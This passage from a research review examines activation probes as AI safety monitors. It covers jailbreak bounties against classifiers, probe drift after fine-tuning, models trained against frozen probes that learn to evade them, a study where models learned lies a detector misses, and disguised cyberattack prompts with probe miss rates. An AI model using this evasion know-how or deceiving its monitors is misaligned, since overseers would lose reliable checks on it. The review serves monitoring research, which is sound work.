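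An attacker's access affects how far such results apply to a deployed monitor. Ordinary users don't see a probe's score or the model's activations, and a provider can suspend accounts that trigger many flags. These barriers make searching for a way past the monitor slower and more expensive. They did not stop the outside experts who broke the cascade, although the cascade monitored text rather than activations.

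### Results from newer models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers for dangerous uses in cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only on specific, simpler tasks.

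The absence of universal jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts is encouraging, but that is too few attempts to show much improvement over the oldest Constitutional Classifiers. In 695,000 attempts against those separate classifiers, testers found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce 0.58 such attacks on average, and none 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two programs covered different kinds of harm and may have attracted different testers.

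Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government received a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because less capable models could do the same work, but still trained a new classifier in response. The classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

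That figure measures how well the classifier handles a known attack, not how hard it would be to find another. It's also unclear from the account whether any of Fable 5's classifiers read activations, so it is indirect evidence about probes.

The dispute over how serious the Amazon finding was shows a problem with counting vulnerabilities: a trivial bypass counts as much as a dangerous one. Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, works on more kinds of task, needs less effort to turn into a real attack, and is easier to discover. Evaluators add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new stays at level 0, whatever its other scores would have been.

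Such a scale depends on what other tools can do at the time, so the same jailbreak can become less serious as those tools improve. It also relies more on judgment than a count does. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the highest severity on the scale, for the later Fable 5.1, though this doesn't rule out less severe ones. Anthropic also reports that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

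Tests of several companies' models show large differences between the models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for jailbreaks at random and with expert guidance. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions weren't always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

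On the leaderboard, a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse, so the counts aren't comparable with Anthropic's. The leaderboard also tests each model together with all its safeguards, so a model that refuses most harmful requests by itself can do well even with a weak monitor. A poor result could mean either that the monitor failed or that the provider had none for that domain.

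## What happens to the signal when the model is fine-tuned?

Red-teamers change only a model's inputs, but developers often change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. Fine-tuning alters the weights that produce the model's activations, so a probe trained beforehand can give wrong results afterward. Sometimes this is a side effect of training for another purpose. In other cases, the training rewards low probe scores, and the model can achieve them without behaving any better.

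### Drift that nobody intends

A probe can fail even when the information it was trained to detect is still in the model's activations. Dingeto showed this by restoring stale probes with an affine map. The nine repaired cases were apparently three models that had been trained further and six pairs of models that had started from different random weights. Dingeto fitted the map on about 7,000 pairs of activations, each pair taken from the two models on the same text.

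A successful repair shows that the fine-tuned model's activations still contain the signal. Suppose each activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the probe reads only x₁. Fine-tuning changes every activation from (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 3x₁ + 1), so the old probe now reads x₂ and does no better than chance. A map fitted on old and new activations can learn to subtract 1 from the second number, divide by 3 and put the result first, so the old probe works again. If fine-tuning had produced (x₂, x₂) instead, no map could recover x₁, because the new activation wouldn't contain it.

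More generally, suppose fine-tuning turns each activation x into x′ = Ax + c, where A is an invertible matrix. The old score is then still available from the new activation:

w · x + b = w · A⁻¹(x′ − c) + b

The right-hand side is also a linear probe on x′, so when a change of this kind breaks an old probe, a new one at the same position can still recover the full signal.

Dingeto's repairs indicate that the information had stayed at the same token and layer in a different form, because a map can only rearrange what the new activation already contains, and a map fitted without labels can't have learned the concept by itself. The change was fairly complex. In the three cases Dingeto analyzed in detail, maps that altered activations along one to four directions recovered almost nothing, while maps that used 16 to 64 directions restored nearly everything.

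Ordinary fine-tuning can also destroy information. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept it easy to tell from the model's activations which of 64 common words had appeared recently. Dingeto then continued training on ordinary text without that objective, so nothing rewarded the model for keeping those words readable. The probes were refitted along the way, but their average AUROC still fell from 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never had the extra objective. Because even refitted probes did worse, realignment would not have helped.

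### How often routine updates break a monitor

Dingeto's models were tiny by current standards. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested the same problem on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are unsafe rather than just unsafe-sounding. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan then updated the models with quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so the model takes fewer resources to run, and with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

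Quantization did little harm to the frozen probes. Only 1.9% lost 0.05 or more AUROC, and none fell below 0.70. After LoRA, 43% lost at least 0.05 and about 14% fell below 0.70. The results were worst after LoRA on a model that Duan had already quantized, where 54% of the probes had a large drop.

These percentages come from thousands of tests but very few fine-tuning runs. The 720 LoRA results cover three fine-tunes of each model, tested with different probes, layers and random subsets of the training data. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to take seriously, but a developer shouldn't expect a rate of 43% from an arbitrary fine-tune.

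Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal-information probes showed a large drop, compared with 8% of those on probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. These probes mostly survived even fine-tuning on refusals, so training that targets a behavior doesn't necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

AUROC also understates the practical damage. The median AUROC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

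Like Dingeto, Duan repaired the probes with maps fitted on unlabeled activations. Of the 216 combinations of model, update, layer and probe that Duan selected for this test, 111 needed repair, and the maps repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC, but the most fragile probes, those for personal information, recovered almost completely. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15 on average, and after realignment they scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random maps and maps fitted on mismatched activations made the probes worse.

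A map that matches the two sets of activations closely overall can still be wrong along the one direction that a probe uses. When Alpman moved probes between different models, better alignment of the activations did not mean better probe results. A developer therefore has to check the repaired probe on labeled examples, even though fitting the map requires none.

A probe can become unreliable even without conventional fine-tuning. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examined models adapted through their prompts, for example by prompt tuning, which trains a sequence of vectors that the model reads along with the user's text. On a version of F1, a probe trained before the adaptation scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the original activations and between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted ones. Refitted probes scored between 0.74 and 0.80. But padding of the same length caused a similar drop, so the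 old probe may have failed largely because the prompt was longer, not because of what the model learned from the adaptation.

### Training against a frozen probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, started with two models that readily helped with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behavior, and the other was an early Mistral 7B that had no such safeguards. At each training step, the model wrote answers to harmful and harmless prompts. A probe at layer 19 scored every token of those answers, and the training then changed the model to reduce the following loss, averaged over tokens:

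loss = max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is the probe's score, and positive values mean "harmful". The loss reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term, the KL penalty, kept the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to those of the original model.

With a frozen probe, the loss went to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 in every run. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to rate how much usable help an answer gives, from 0 to 1.

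The models had learned an easy way to evade the probe, which was to lower the scores of all answers. Suppose every token in a harmful answer scores +2 and every token in a harmless one scores −2. Adding the same vector to all the activations can lower every score by 3, to −1 and −5. The loss is then zero, but the two groups are still 4 apart, and a threshold of −3 would separate them as well as 0 did before. The researchers' plots show the same thing in Llama. The scores of both groups fell together until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary, and the groups remained separable.

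This is translation, though it is easy to mistake for relocation. The signal was still at the tokens and layer the monitor was already reading.

### Keeping the probe up to date

In other runs, the researchers trained the probe further after every change to the model, using the changed model's activations on the same labeled harmful and harmless texts. Shifting all activations together then achieves little, because the probe's boundary soon shifts with them. To keep the loss low, the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those of harmless text.

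The table gives harmfulness on 40 held-out requests and the best-layer AUROC of a linear probe that the researchers refitted after training. The "set of 16" is a group of nonlinear probes, any one of which can flag a token.

| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Refitted probe, Mistral | Refitted probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
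| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Frozen set of 16 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Updated set of 16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Updating the probes mattered far more than using more of them. Fitting new probes after every step also worked, though less consistently.

The last two columns barely change across rows, while harmfulness ranges from 0.76 to 0.01. A refitted probe's AUROC is therefore almost useless for judging whether a model helps with harmful requests. It measures whether the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, which a safe model needs to do as much as an unsafe one.

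The texts in this test also came from an existing dataset, and the trained models only read them. A high AUROC on such texts is encouraging, but a model might represent its own harmful answers differently after training. A stricter test would use harmful answers the trained model wrote itself, but these are hard to collect because the model has nearly stopped producing them.

### Disrupted answers and more honest ones

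The models trained against updated probes became less harmful without learning to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers to harmful prompts. Some answers changed the subject, or looked like compliance but left out anything usable. The Llama model's answer to a request for a bomb-making tutorial described a "bomb" in cooking as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken. They repeated a sentence over and over or counted upward in an empty numbered list.

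The loss helps explain this, because it rewards any text that the probe scores as harmless, whether or not it is a good answer. StrongREJECT doesn't penalize broken text either, since a useless answer gives no harmful help. The damage was mostly limited to harmful prompts. The models in the table kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tests and refused at most 6% of a set of harmless requests that sounded unsafe.

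One of the recipe answers also shows how pooling affects a monitor. A refitted probe gave the answer a low average score, but its highest scores were on the word "bomb". A monitor that averages scores over tokens would correctly let the recipe through, while one that takes the maximum might flag it.

The new behavior was fragile. When the Zurich and Tübingen researchers fine-tuned one of their safest Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the original Llama 3, which had conventional safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training may easily override the small LoRA update that had made the models safe, but they did not test this.

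To make Qwen3-14B more honest, the researchers trained it against deception probes on layers 20 to 35. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with sets of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, and the model often challenged false premises. For example, when asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, it replied that the evidence for the animal was overwhelming.

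These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best version from each training run by its score on the same prompts, of which MASK had only 100. The difference between 0.47 and 0.75 is still about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gain from the single linear probe is less certain.

After fine-tuning, refitted deception probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on data like their training data, about the same as before. They scored only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, close to the 0.73 scored by the original model's probe. Fine-tuning preserved the signal that the probes could detect, but that signal had never covered much of the dishonesty that MASK measures.

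### Toxicity and probes held back from training

When a probe's score is part of the loss, training can push activations directly across the probe's boundary. A developer can also use the probe indirectly, to choose which of several answers the model should imitate. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared the two methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, by having it reply to toxic online comments.

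The direct method fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. The indirect method used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. A probe chose the least and most toxic of five replies to form each pair. In a comparison run, a text classifier chose them instead.

Wehner and Fritz then tested the probes used in training, probes they had trained beforehand but held out, and probes refitted on the changed model. All of them read the mean activation of the reply at layer 20. The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time.

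| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes, AUROC | Held-out probes, AUROC | Refitted probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
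| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After fine-tuning with the one-probe penalty, the probe used in the loss did slightly worse than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, while a refitted probe did as well as ever. This is consistent with mild evasion of that particular probe. The penalty had little effect on behavior, reducing toxic replies from 38 to 35 out of 100.

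The DPO results are more surprising, because the largest loss of signal came from the run that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model learning to prefer answers with low probe scores has to keep the features that distinguish those answers, whereas a text classifier provides no such incentive.

One result gives reason to doubt that explanation. After DPO with the text classifier, the refitted probes did worse than the old held-out ones (0.770 against 0.866). Both sets are linear probes on the same layer, so ideal refitting would have found a probe at least as good as the old ones. The low figure must partly reflect how Wehner and Fritz trained or tested the new probes. They ran each experiment with one random seed and describe the results as noisy, so the ranking of the DPO runs could easily change.

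AUROC also doesn't change when all scores shift uniformly, as in the shift that caused the frozen probes to fail in the Zurich and Tübingen study. Wehner and Fritz think their penalty mainly shifted the scores, and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

Held-out probes can help reveal such a shift because they often point in other directions. In this study, probes trained on different samples from the same model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. At that similarity, if training moves every activation directly against one probe's weights, the score of another probe with weights of equal length falls by only a quarter as much. The updated probes in the Zurich and Tübingen study turned by up to about 90° during training, but this result should be interpreted with caution. A cosine of 0.25 is an angle of about 76°, so two good probes can differ nearly that much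 even if the model hasn't changed.

### Lie detectors that label training data

In the toxicity study, the probe rewarded the behavior the developers wanted. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) created a harder case by simulating reviewers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless a lie detector flags it. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

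The dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the model has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector was a linear probe on the last token in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

Cundy and Gleave trained the model either with DPO, using the labeled pairs of answers, or with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers of its own and learns from their rewards. With GRPO, the model became far more deceptive when the detector was less accurate. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and when it caught 57%, 93% were. Deception rates rose above 85% once the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. With DPO, they stayed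 below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

Simple arithmetic shows that the GRPO models had learned more than a general preference for lying. If the detector catches a share p of lies, an average lie earns:

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A lie earns more on average than the 1 point for telling the truth only if p, the chance that the detector catches it, is below one third. At p = 0.7, the average lie earns −0.1. A model that still lies most of the time must have learned to tell lies that the detector misses more often than usual.

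Exploration during training makes it easier for a model to find lies that the detector misses. With GRPO, the model generates several answers to the same question and learns which ones score well, while with DPO it learns from only one fixed pair. Cundy and Gleave found that DPO models picked up the reviewers' overall preference for lies to some extent but seemed largely unable to tailor their answers to the detector.

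The KL penalty also mattered because it held the model close to a more honest starting point. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, deception approached zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and the wording became repetitive. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

The detector always used activations from the original Llama as it processed the answers, never those of the trained model. Training could therefore lower the detector's score only by changing the text, so these results are not evidence that a signal moved inside the model. Some of the signal also survived, since many deceptive answers scored below the threshold but well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false positives.

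### Should developers train on model internals?

The best-known name for training on interpretability signals comes from *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Mowshowitz holds that developers should never do it. The reason is that a model may learn to evade the tools developers use to audit it without behaving any better, and the monitor would then report no problem.

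In a 2026 essay, *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defended research on the subject, which is a more limited claim than saying that companies should already do it. Much of the case for such research rests on the weakness of training on outputs, which rewards answers that look good. A capable model might learn to produce such answers without adopting the intended behavior. If a probe can detect the difference internally, it provides information that the outputs don't.

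In the experiments, frozen probes failed as Mowshowitz's argument predicts, and GRPO produced models that lied without triggering their detector. But training with updated probes improved behavior, and new probes could still detect the concept, which is evidence against the claim that such training always ruins monitoring.

In all three studies, the researchers knew that the frozen probes had failed because another model or classifier could read the answers and judge whether they were harmful, toxic or deceptive. Probes would be most valuable for deception that nobody can recognize from the text. Without another way to check, however, a falling score could mean either that the model had become less deceptive or that the probe had stopped detecting its deception. Updating the probe might not solve this, because it requires correctly labeled examples, and lies that nobody can recognize are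 hard to label.

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers trained for at most 50 steps on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the method would withstand stronger optimization. Cundy and Gleave say that lie detectors become more accurate on larger models, but that larger models may also need fewer examples to discover what a detector misses.

This evidence makes it hard to justify either an absolute ban on research or relying on a probe's score after training against it. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitors that aren't used in the training. These would preserve the independent check that Mowshowitz fears losing, as long as training against one probe doesn't also defeat the others.

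### Has anyone seen a signal move?

To show that the signal had moved, researchers would need to refit probes at many tokens and layers, before and after training, and find that the signal had weakened at the old positions and strengthened at others. None of the three training studies found this, but only one looked across layers.

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers refitted a linear probe at every layer after every training step in their harmfulness runs. Harmfulness stayed readable in almost all layers throughout, even though the training targeted only layer 19. Some later layers became harder to read only in the runs where the researchers fitted entirely new probes at each step. This weakening was local, and it would count as relocation only if the signal had also grown stronger somewhere else.

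This test had little chance of detecting signal growth in new layers, because harmfulness was already readable in most of them. The result shows that training against one layer left plenty of signal in the others. It gives little evidence about whether the signal moved between tokens, because the researchers didn't compare token positions. The signal could shift from one part of an answer to another while a layer's AUROC stayed about the same.

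The repairs after ordinary drift are stronger evidence that the signal did not move to other layers or tokens, at least in those models. Duan's maps used activations from the same layer and token as the original probe and recovered nearly all of the lost performance in the worst-affected groups. Duan also found that drift can affect some tokens more than others. In 12 comparisons, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030.

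In the reinforcement learning run on coding tasks, refitting recovered only about half of what a frozen probe had lost. The signal may have relocated, but this is unproven.

When training penalizes the score of a frozen linear probe, translation is likely to happen before relocation. The fastest way to lower the score w · x + b is to move x directly against w, and training does this at exactly the positions the probe reads. Relocation would require the model to compute the information elsewhere and remove it from its old position, which is unnecessary as long as a simple shift reduces the loss to zero.

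When that shortcut stopped working in the harmfulness runs, the models changed what they wrote, which was evidently easier than hiding the signal from a probe that kept adapting. These runs did not reward harmful help, so a model that gained more from harmful answers might respond differently. Cundy and Gleave did reward lies, but their detector read a separate, unchanged model, so it could not show whether the trained model would have hidden the signal internally.

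### Models with no conflict to detect

Realignment and refitting can restore a signal only if the model still has the internal state that the probe was meant to detect. Probes almost entirely missed Haralambiev's model without internal conflict, which lacked that state. Reading more tokens or layers would not help a conflict detector if the model had no conflict at any of them.

Such a model may still contain other signs of the behavior. If it writes hostile text, for example, a probe for hostility might detect the hostility even when a probe for deception detects nothing. Developers would have to choose a different target for the probe, so they would need to know what kind of behavior to look for.

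This possibility also complicates the honesty results. A model can satisfy a deception probe by no longer saying things it represents as false, or by still saying them but no longer representing them as false. MASK can't always distinguish these outcomes, because it checks answers against the model's stated beliefs. If training led a model to believe a falsehood and repeat it consistently, MASK would count its answers as honest.

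In the three examples that the Zurich and Tübingen researchers print in full, the trained models answered correctly when asked plainly, so their beliefs on those questions had apparently not changed. The refitted probes' high scores on other data also suggest that the model still distinguished honest statements from dishonest ones. But that data consists of lies that a model told on instruction, and there is no reason to expect a model that sincerely held a false belief to represent its statements in the same way.

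## Are selective monitors easier to evade than dense ones?

The evidence mostly favors selective monitors, which put most of their weight on a few tokens, over dense monitors, which weight every token they read equally. In the one study that ran many pooling rules against the same disguised attacks, the plain mean missed the most when thresholds were strict enough to keep false alarms rare. An attacker could try to evade a selective monitor by hiding the heavily weighted tokens or drawing the weight away from them, a weak point that dense monitors don't have. However, the weaknesses of selective monitors are mainly in training and false alarms.

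### Learning where to look

An attention probe can detect a telltale word but give it too little weight, as it did with the "jammer" request in tests by McKenzie and colleagues. In other hand-written tests, ethical-sounding language in an unethical request could make the probe fail, and the word "emergency" made it flag a harmless question about a food delivery. But they ran these tests only on the attention probe. A probe that averages token scores might have failed on the same prompts, since reassuring words with low scores also lower an average.

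Training gives an attention probe little reason to learn its weights when the evidence is rare. Let a be the share of the total weight on the telltale tokens, v_h their value and v₀ the value of all other tokens:

score = a·v_h + (1 − a)·v₀

If training raises the attention logits of the telltale tokens by a small amount g, the score changes by about:

a(1 − a)(v_h − v₀)·g

In the earlier example, ten harmful tokens have a value of 5 and the rest have a value of −0.5. If the probe starts with equal weights, then in a text of 50 tokens, a is 0.2 and the score rises by 0.88 per unit of g. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a is 0.01 and the score rises by only 0.054 per unit of g, about a sixteenth as much. If the values are all equal, as they may nearly be at the start of training, changing the weights does not change the score.

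Poor results for attention pooling in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* suggest that a shortage of harmful examples makes this worse. The study's safety probes were trained on 600 prompts from each of two datasets to predict whether a separate safety model would label a reply unsafe, and most of the replies were safe. Giving the rarer unsafe replies more weight in training helped the attention probes substantially but did little for mean probes, whose AUROC rose by 0.4 points in one comparison and fell by 0.2 to 2.1 points in the other three. This contrast suggests that a shortage of harmful examples mainly makes it harder for probes to learn which tokens to attend to, and has much less effect on how well they learn what to detect.

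The results for reply length were less consistent. On one dataset, attention fell furthest behind the mean on long replies, as the formula predicts. On the other, the largest gap remaining after balancing was on medium-length replies.

The failure also depended on how the study represented activations. To make probes portable between models, it replaced each activation with a list of its distances to 600 reference examples. When the researchers used ordinary activations instead, attention did about as well as the mean, so rare evidence can't be the whole explanation. The study shows that a selective monitor can be less accurate than a dense one, but it didn't test whether selective monitors are easier to evade.

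McKenzie and colleagues found a similar dependence on data. Their mean probe did best with few training examples, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more. A developer with a small dataset therefore has a good reason to start with a mean probe.

### What it takes to lower each score

Selective monitors are also more exposed to disturbances at a single token. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of typing errors, found that a typo strongly rotates the activation at the mistyped token, but the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has one telltale token, and a typo lowers its score from 5 to −0.5. The maximum score falls by 5.5 and the mean by only 0.0055. But the token added only 0.005 to the mean before the typo, so the mean's stability is of little use.

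A monitor that takes the maximum score is harder to evade when the evidence covers several tokens, because every token must score below the threshold. Suppose a disguise hides each of ten telltale tokens with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The chance that it hides all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the monitor still catches the text 89% of the time. If the text has 50 tokens, a monitor that takes the mean, with its threshold at 0, catches it only when at least five of the ten remain unhidden, which happens about 3% of the time.

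Real disguises don't hide tokens independently, and if the scores of all the telltale tokens drop together, no pooling rule will help. Taking the maximum score has the largest advantage when a disguise hides some of those tokens but not others.

The maximum raises false alarms and is weak on thinly spread evidence, so arithmetic alone can't show which pooling rule is harder to evade. Accuracy on ordinary text can't show it either. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules in 20 compliance domains with no attacker involved, on texts of at most 512 tokens. The last token did best, with an average AUROC of 0.952, followed by a mean over the reply (0.932), a maximum (0.885), and a mean over all tokens (0.853). The last-token rule was the most accurate, but it might also be the easiest to disturb because it relies on a single token.

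### The Gemini red-teaming set

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes, which detect cyberattack requests, on 431 such requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them. A second model checked that each disguised request still produced a harmful answer, because the rewriting could have made some requests harmless. The table shows the results at the study's usual thresholds. "Harmless security questions" are short, legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

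| Monitor | Disguised attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 47.56% | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 14.15% | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 43.39% | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with maxima at test time | 3.94% | 1.88% | 17.45% | 43.97% |
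| Rolling-mean attention | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% |
| Rolling-mean attention, with the MultiMax rule at test time | 22.97% | 0.5% | 12.75% | 1.85% |
| MultiMax | 44.78% | 0.3% | 4.70% | 7.76% |

Judged by misses alone, the mean is slightly worse than attention and rolling-mean attention, missing 205 of the 431 attacks compared with 187 and 183. Its gap of 5.1 percentage points with rolling-mean attention is only about 1.5 times the standard error of that gap, so chance could explain it. The MultiMax rule seems much better, with 99 misses, and the attention probe with maxima seems better still, with 17.

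That last probe also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, which would rule it out for most uses. It might miss few attacks because it recognizes them better, or simply because it flags more prompts of every kind.

### Why false positive rates have to match

Lowering a monitor's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a low miss rate alone doesn't show that a monitor is better at telling attacks from harmless text. Kramár and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, which allow a more closely matched comparison.

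| Monitor, stricter threshold | Disguised attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 83.06% | 0.06% | 2.68% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 26.91% | 0.35% | 12.08% | 4.19% |
| Attention | 47.56% | 0.08% | 3.36% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with maxima at test time | 41.53% | 0.13% | 7.38% | 3.82% |
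| Rolling-mean attention | 69.61% | 0.21% | 2.01% | 0.37% |
| Rolling-mean attention, with the MultiMax rule at test time | 53.13% | 0.04% | 6.04% | 0.49% |
| MultiMax | 71.93% | 0.18% | 2.68% | 3.33% |

The mean and attention probes now have almost the same false positive rate. They flagged about 20 and 27 of 33,132 short ordinary prompts, respectively, and no long ones. But the mean probe missed 358 attacks, compared with 205 for the attention probe. Most of this difference was hidden at the usual thresholds, where the mean probe flagged more than three times as many short ordinary prompts as the attention probe.

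Matching also removes most of the apparent advantage of taking maxima. At the usual thresholds, the attention probe with maxima had a miss rate on attacks 39 percentage points lower than the ordinary attention probe's. At the stricter thresholds, its miss rate was 6 points lower, and it still flagged more harmless prompts of every kind in the table.

Which monitor performs better can depend on the harmless prompts a developer uses to match their false-positive rates. At the usual thresholds, rolling-mean attention with the MultiMax rule flagged fewer short ordinary prompts than the version without it and missed far fewer attacks. But the rates suggest that it flagged 19 of 149 harmless security questions, compared with 10 for the other version. With the stricter threshold it flagged 9, about as many as the other version did at its usual threshold, but it then missed 53% of attacks, compared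 with 42% for the other version. The MultiMax rule might therefore suit a company whose customers rarely ask about security better than one that serves security researchers.

The two tables can be compared only approximately, because their results must come from different training runs. On a separate set of known jailbreaks, the attention probe missed 2.40% at the usual threshold and 1.65% at the stricter one, but raising a single probe's threshold can't make it miss fewer attacks.

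A badly chosen threshold can also make a dense monitor look ineffective. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a mean-pooled probe missed evasive prompts at its default threshold but caught them all when the threshold was set for 1% false positives. Max pooling and harm-weighted pooling also caught them all at that false-positive rate.

### Was the set aimed at any of the probes?

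The attacks in the Gemini researchers' "adaptive red teaming" test did not adapt to each probe. In early experiments, an attacking model had up to ten attempts and learned after each one whether it had bypassed a monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt independently, so the researchers dropped the feedback. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. The researchers do not name the monitor used in these experiments.

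The test then used the same 431 prompts for every probe. These can't all be prompts that got past one of the monitors in the first table, because that monitor would then have missed 100% of them. The unnamed monitor may still have influenced the results, since improved instructions could produce disguises that work especially well against similar monitors. At most, then, the test shows how well the probes detect disguises made for something else, not which probe would take longest to evade if someone targeted it.

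Another problem with comparing the mean and attention probes is that the attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network before pooling, while the mean probe is purely linear. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that their training setup, which they had tuned for larger probes, handicapped linear ones. On a collection of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a standard logistic regression from earlier work. Some of the mean probe's poor performance may therefore come from weak training rather than from averaging.

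Comparing the moving average with the mean is a fairer test, because both use linear probes trained in the same way and differ only in pooling. At the usual thresholds, the two flagged almost the same share of short ordinary prompts, but the mean missed 48% of the disguised attacks and the moving average missed 14%. Part of that gap arose because the moving average was more likely to flag security questions. At its stricter threshold, the moving average flagged about as many of those questions as the mean did at its usual threshold, and only a third as many short ordinary prompts. It then missed 27% of the attacks, still fewer than the mean's 48%.

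The gap was even larger for known jailbreaks. The researchers applied public jailbreak methods to their short attacks, producing 17,108 test prompts. At the usual thresholds, the mean missed 70% of them, the moving average 2.95% and attention 2.40%. Many jailbreaks add text to the original request, so dilution is a likely cause, although the study didn't test this directly.

On short inputs, these results contradict the idea that selective monitors are easier to evade. The moving average is still a poor choice for a general monitor because, even with its stricter threshold, it flagged 67% of harmless conversations about security, while the mean flagged 8% at its usual threshold.

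### Between one token and all of them

Developers can train a monitor on scores averaged over a short window of neighboring tokens, a middle option between averaging every token's score and using only the highest. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained monitors with different window lengths and tested them on stored jailbreak attempts. Attack success was lowest with windows of around 16 tokens and rose with much shorter or much longer ones. They set every threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so differences in false alarms on that traffic can't explain the result.

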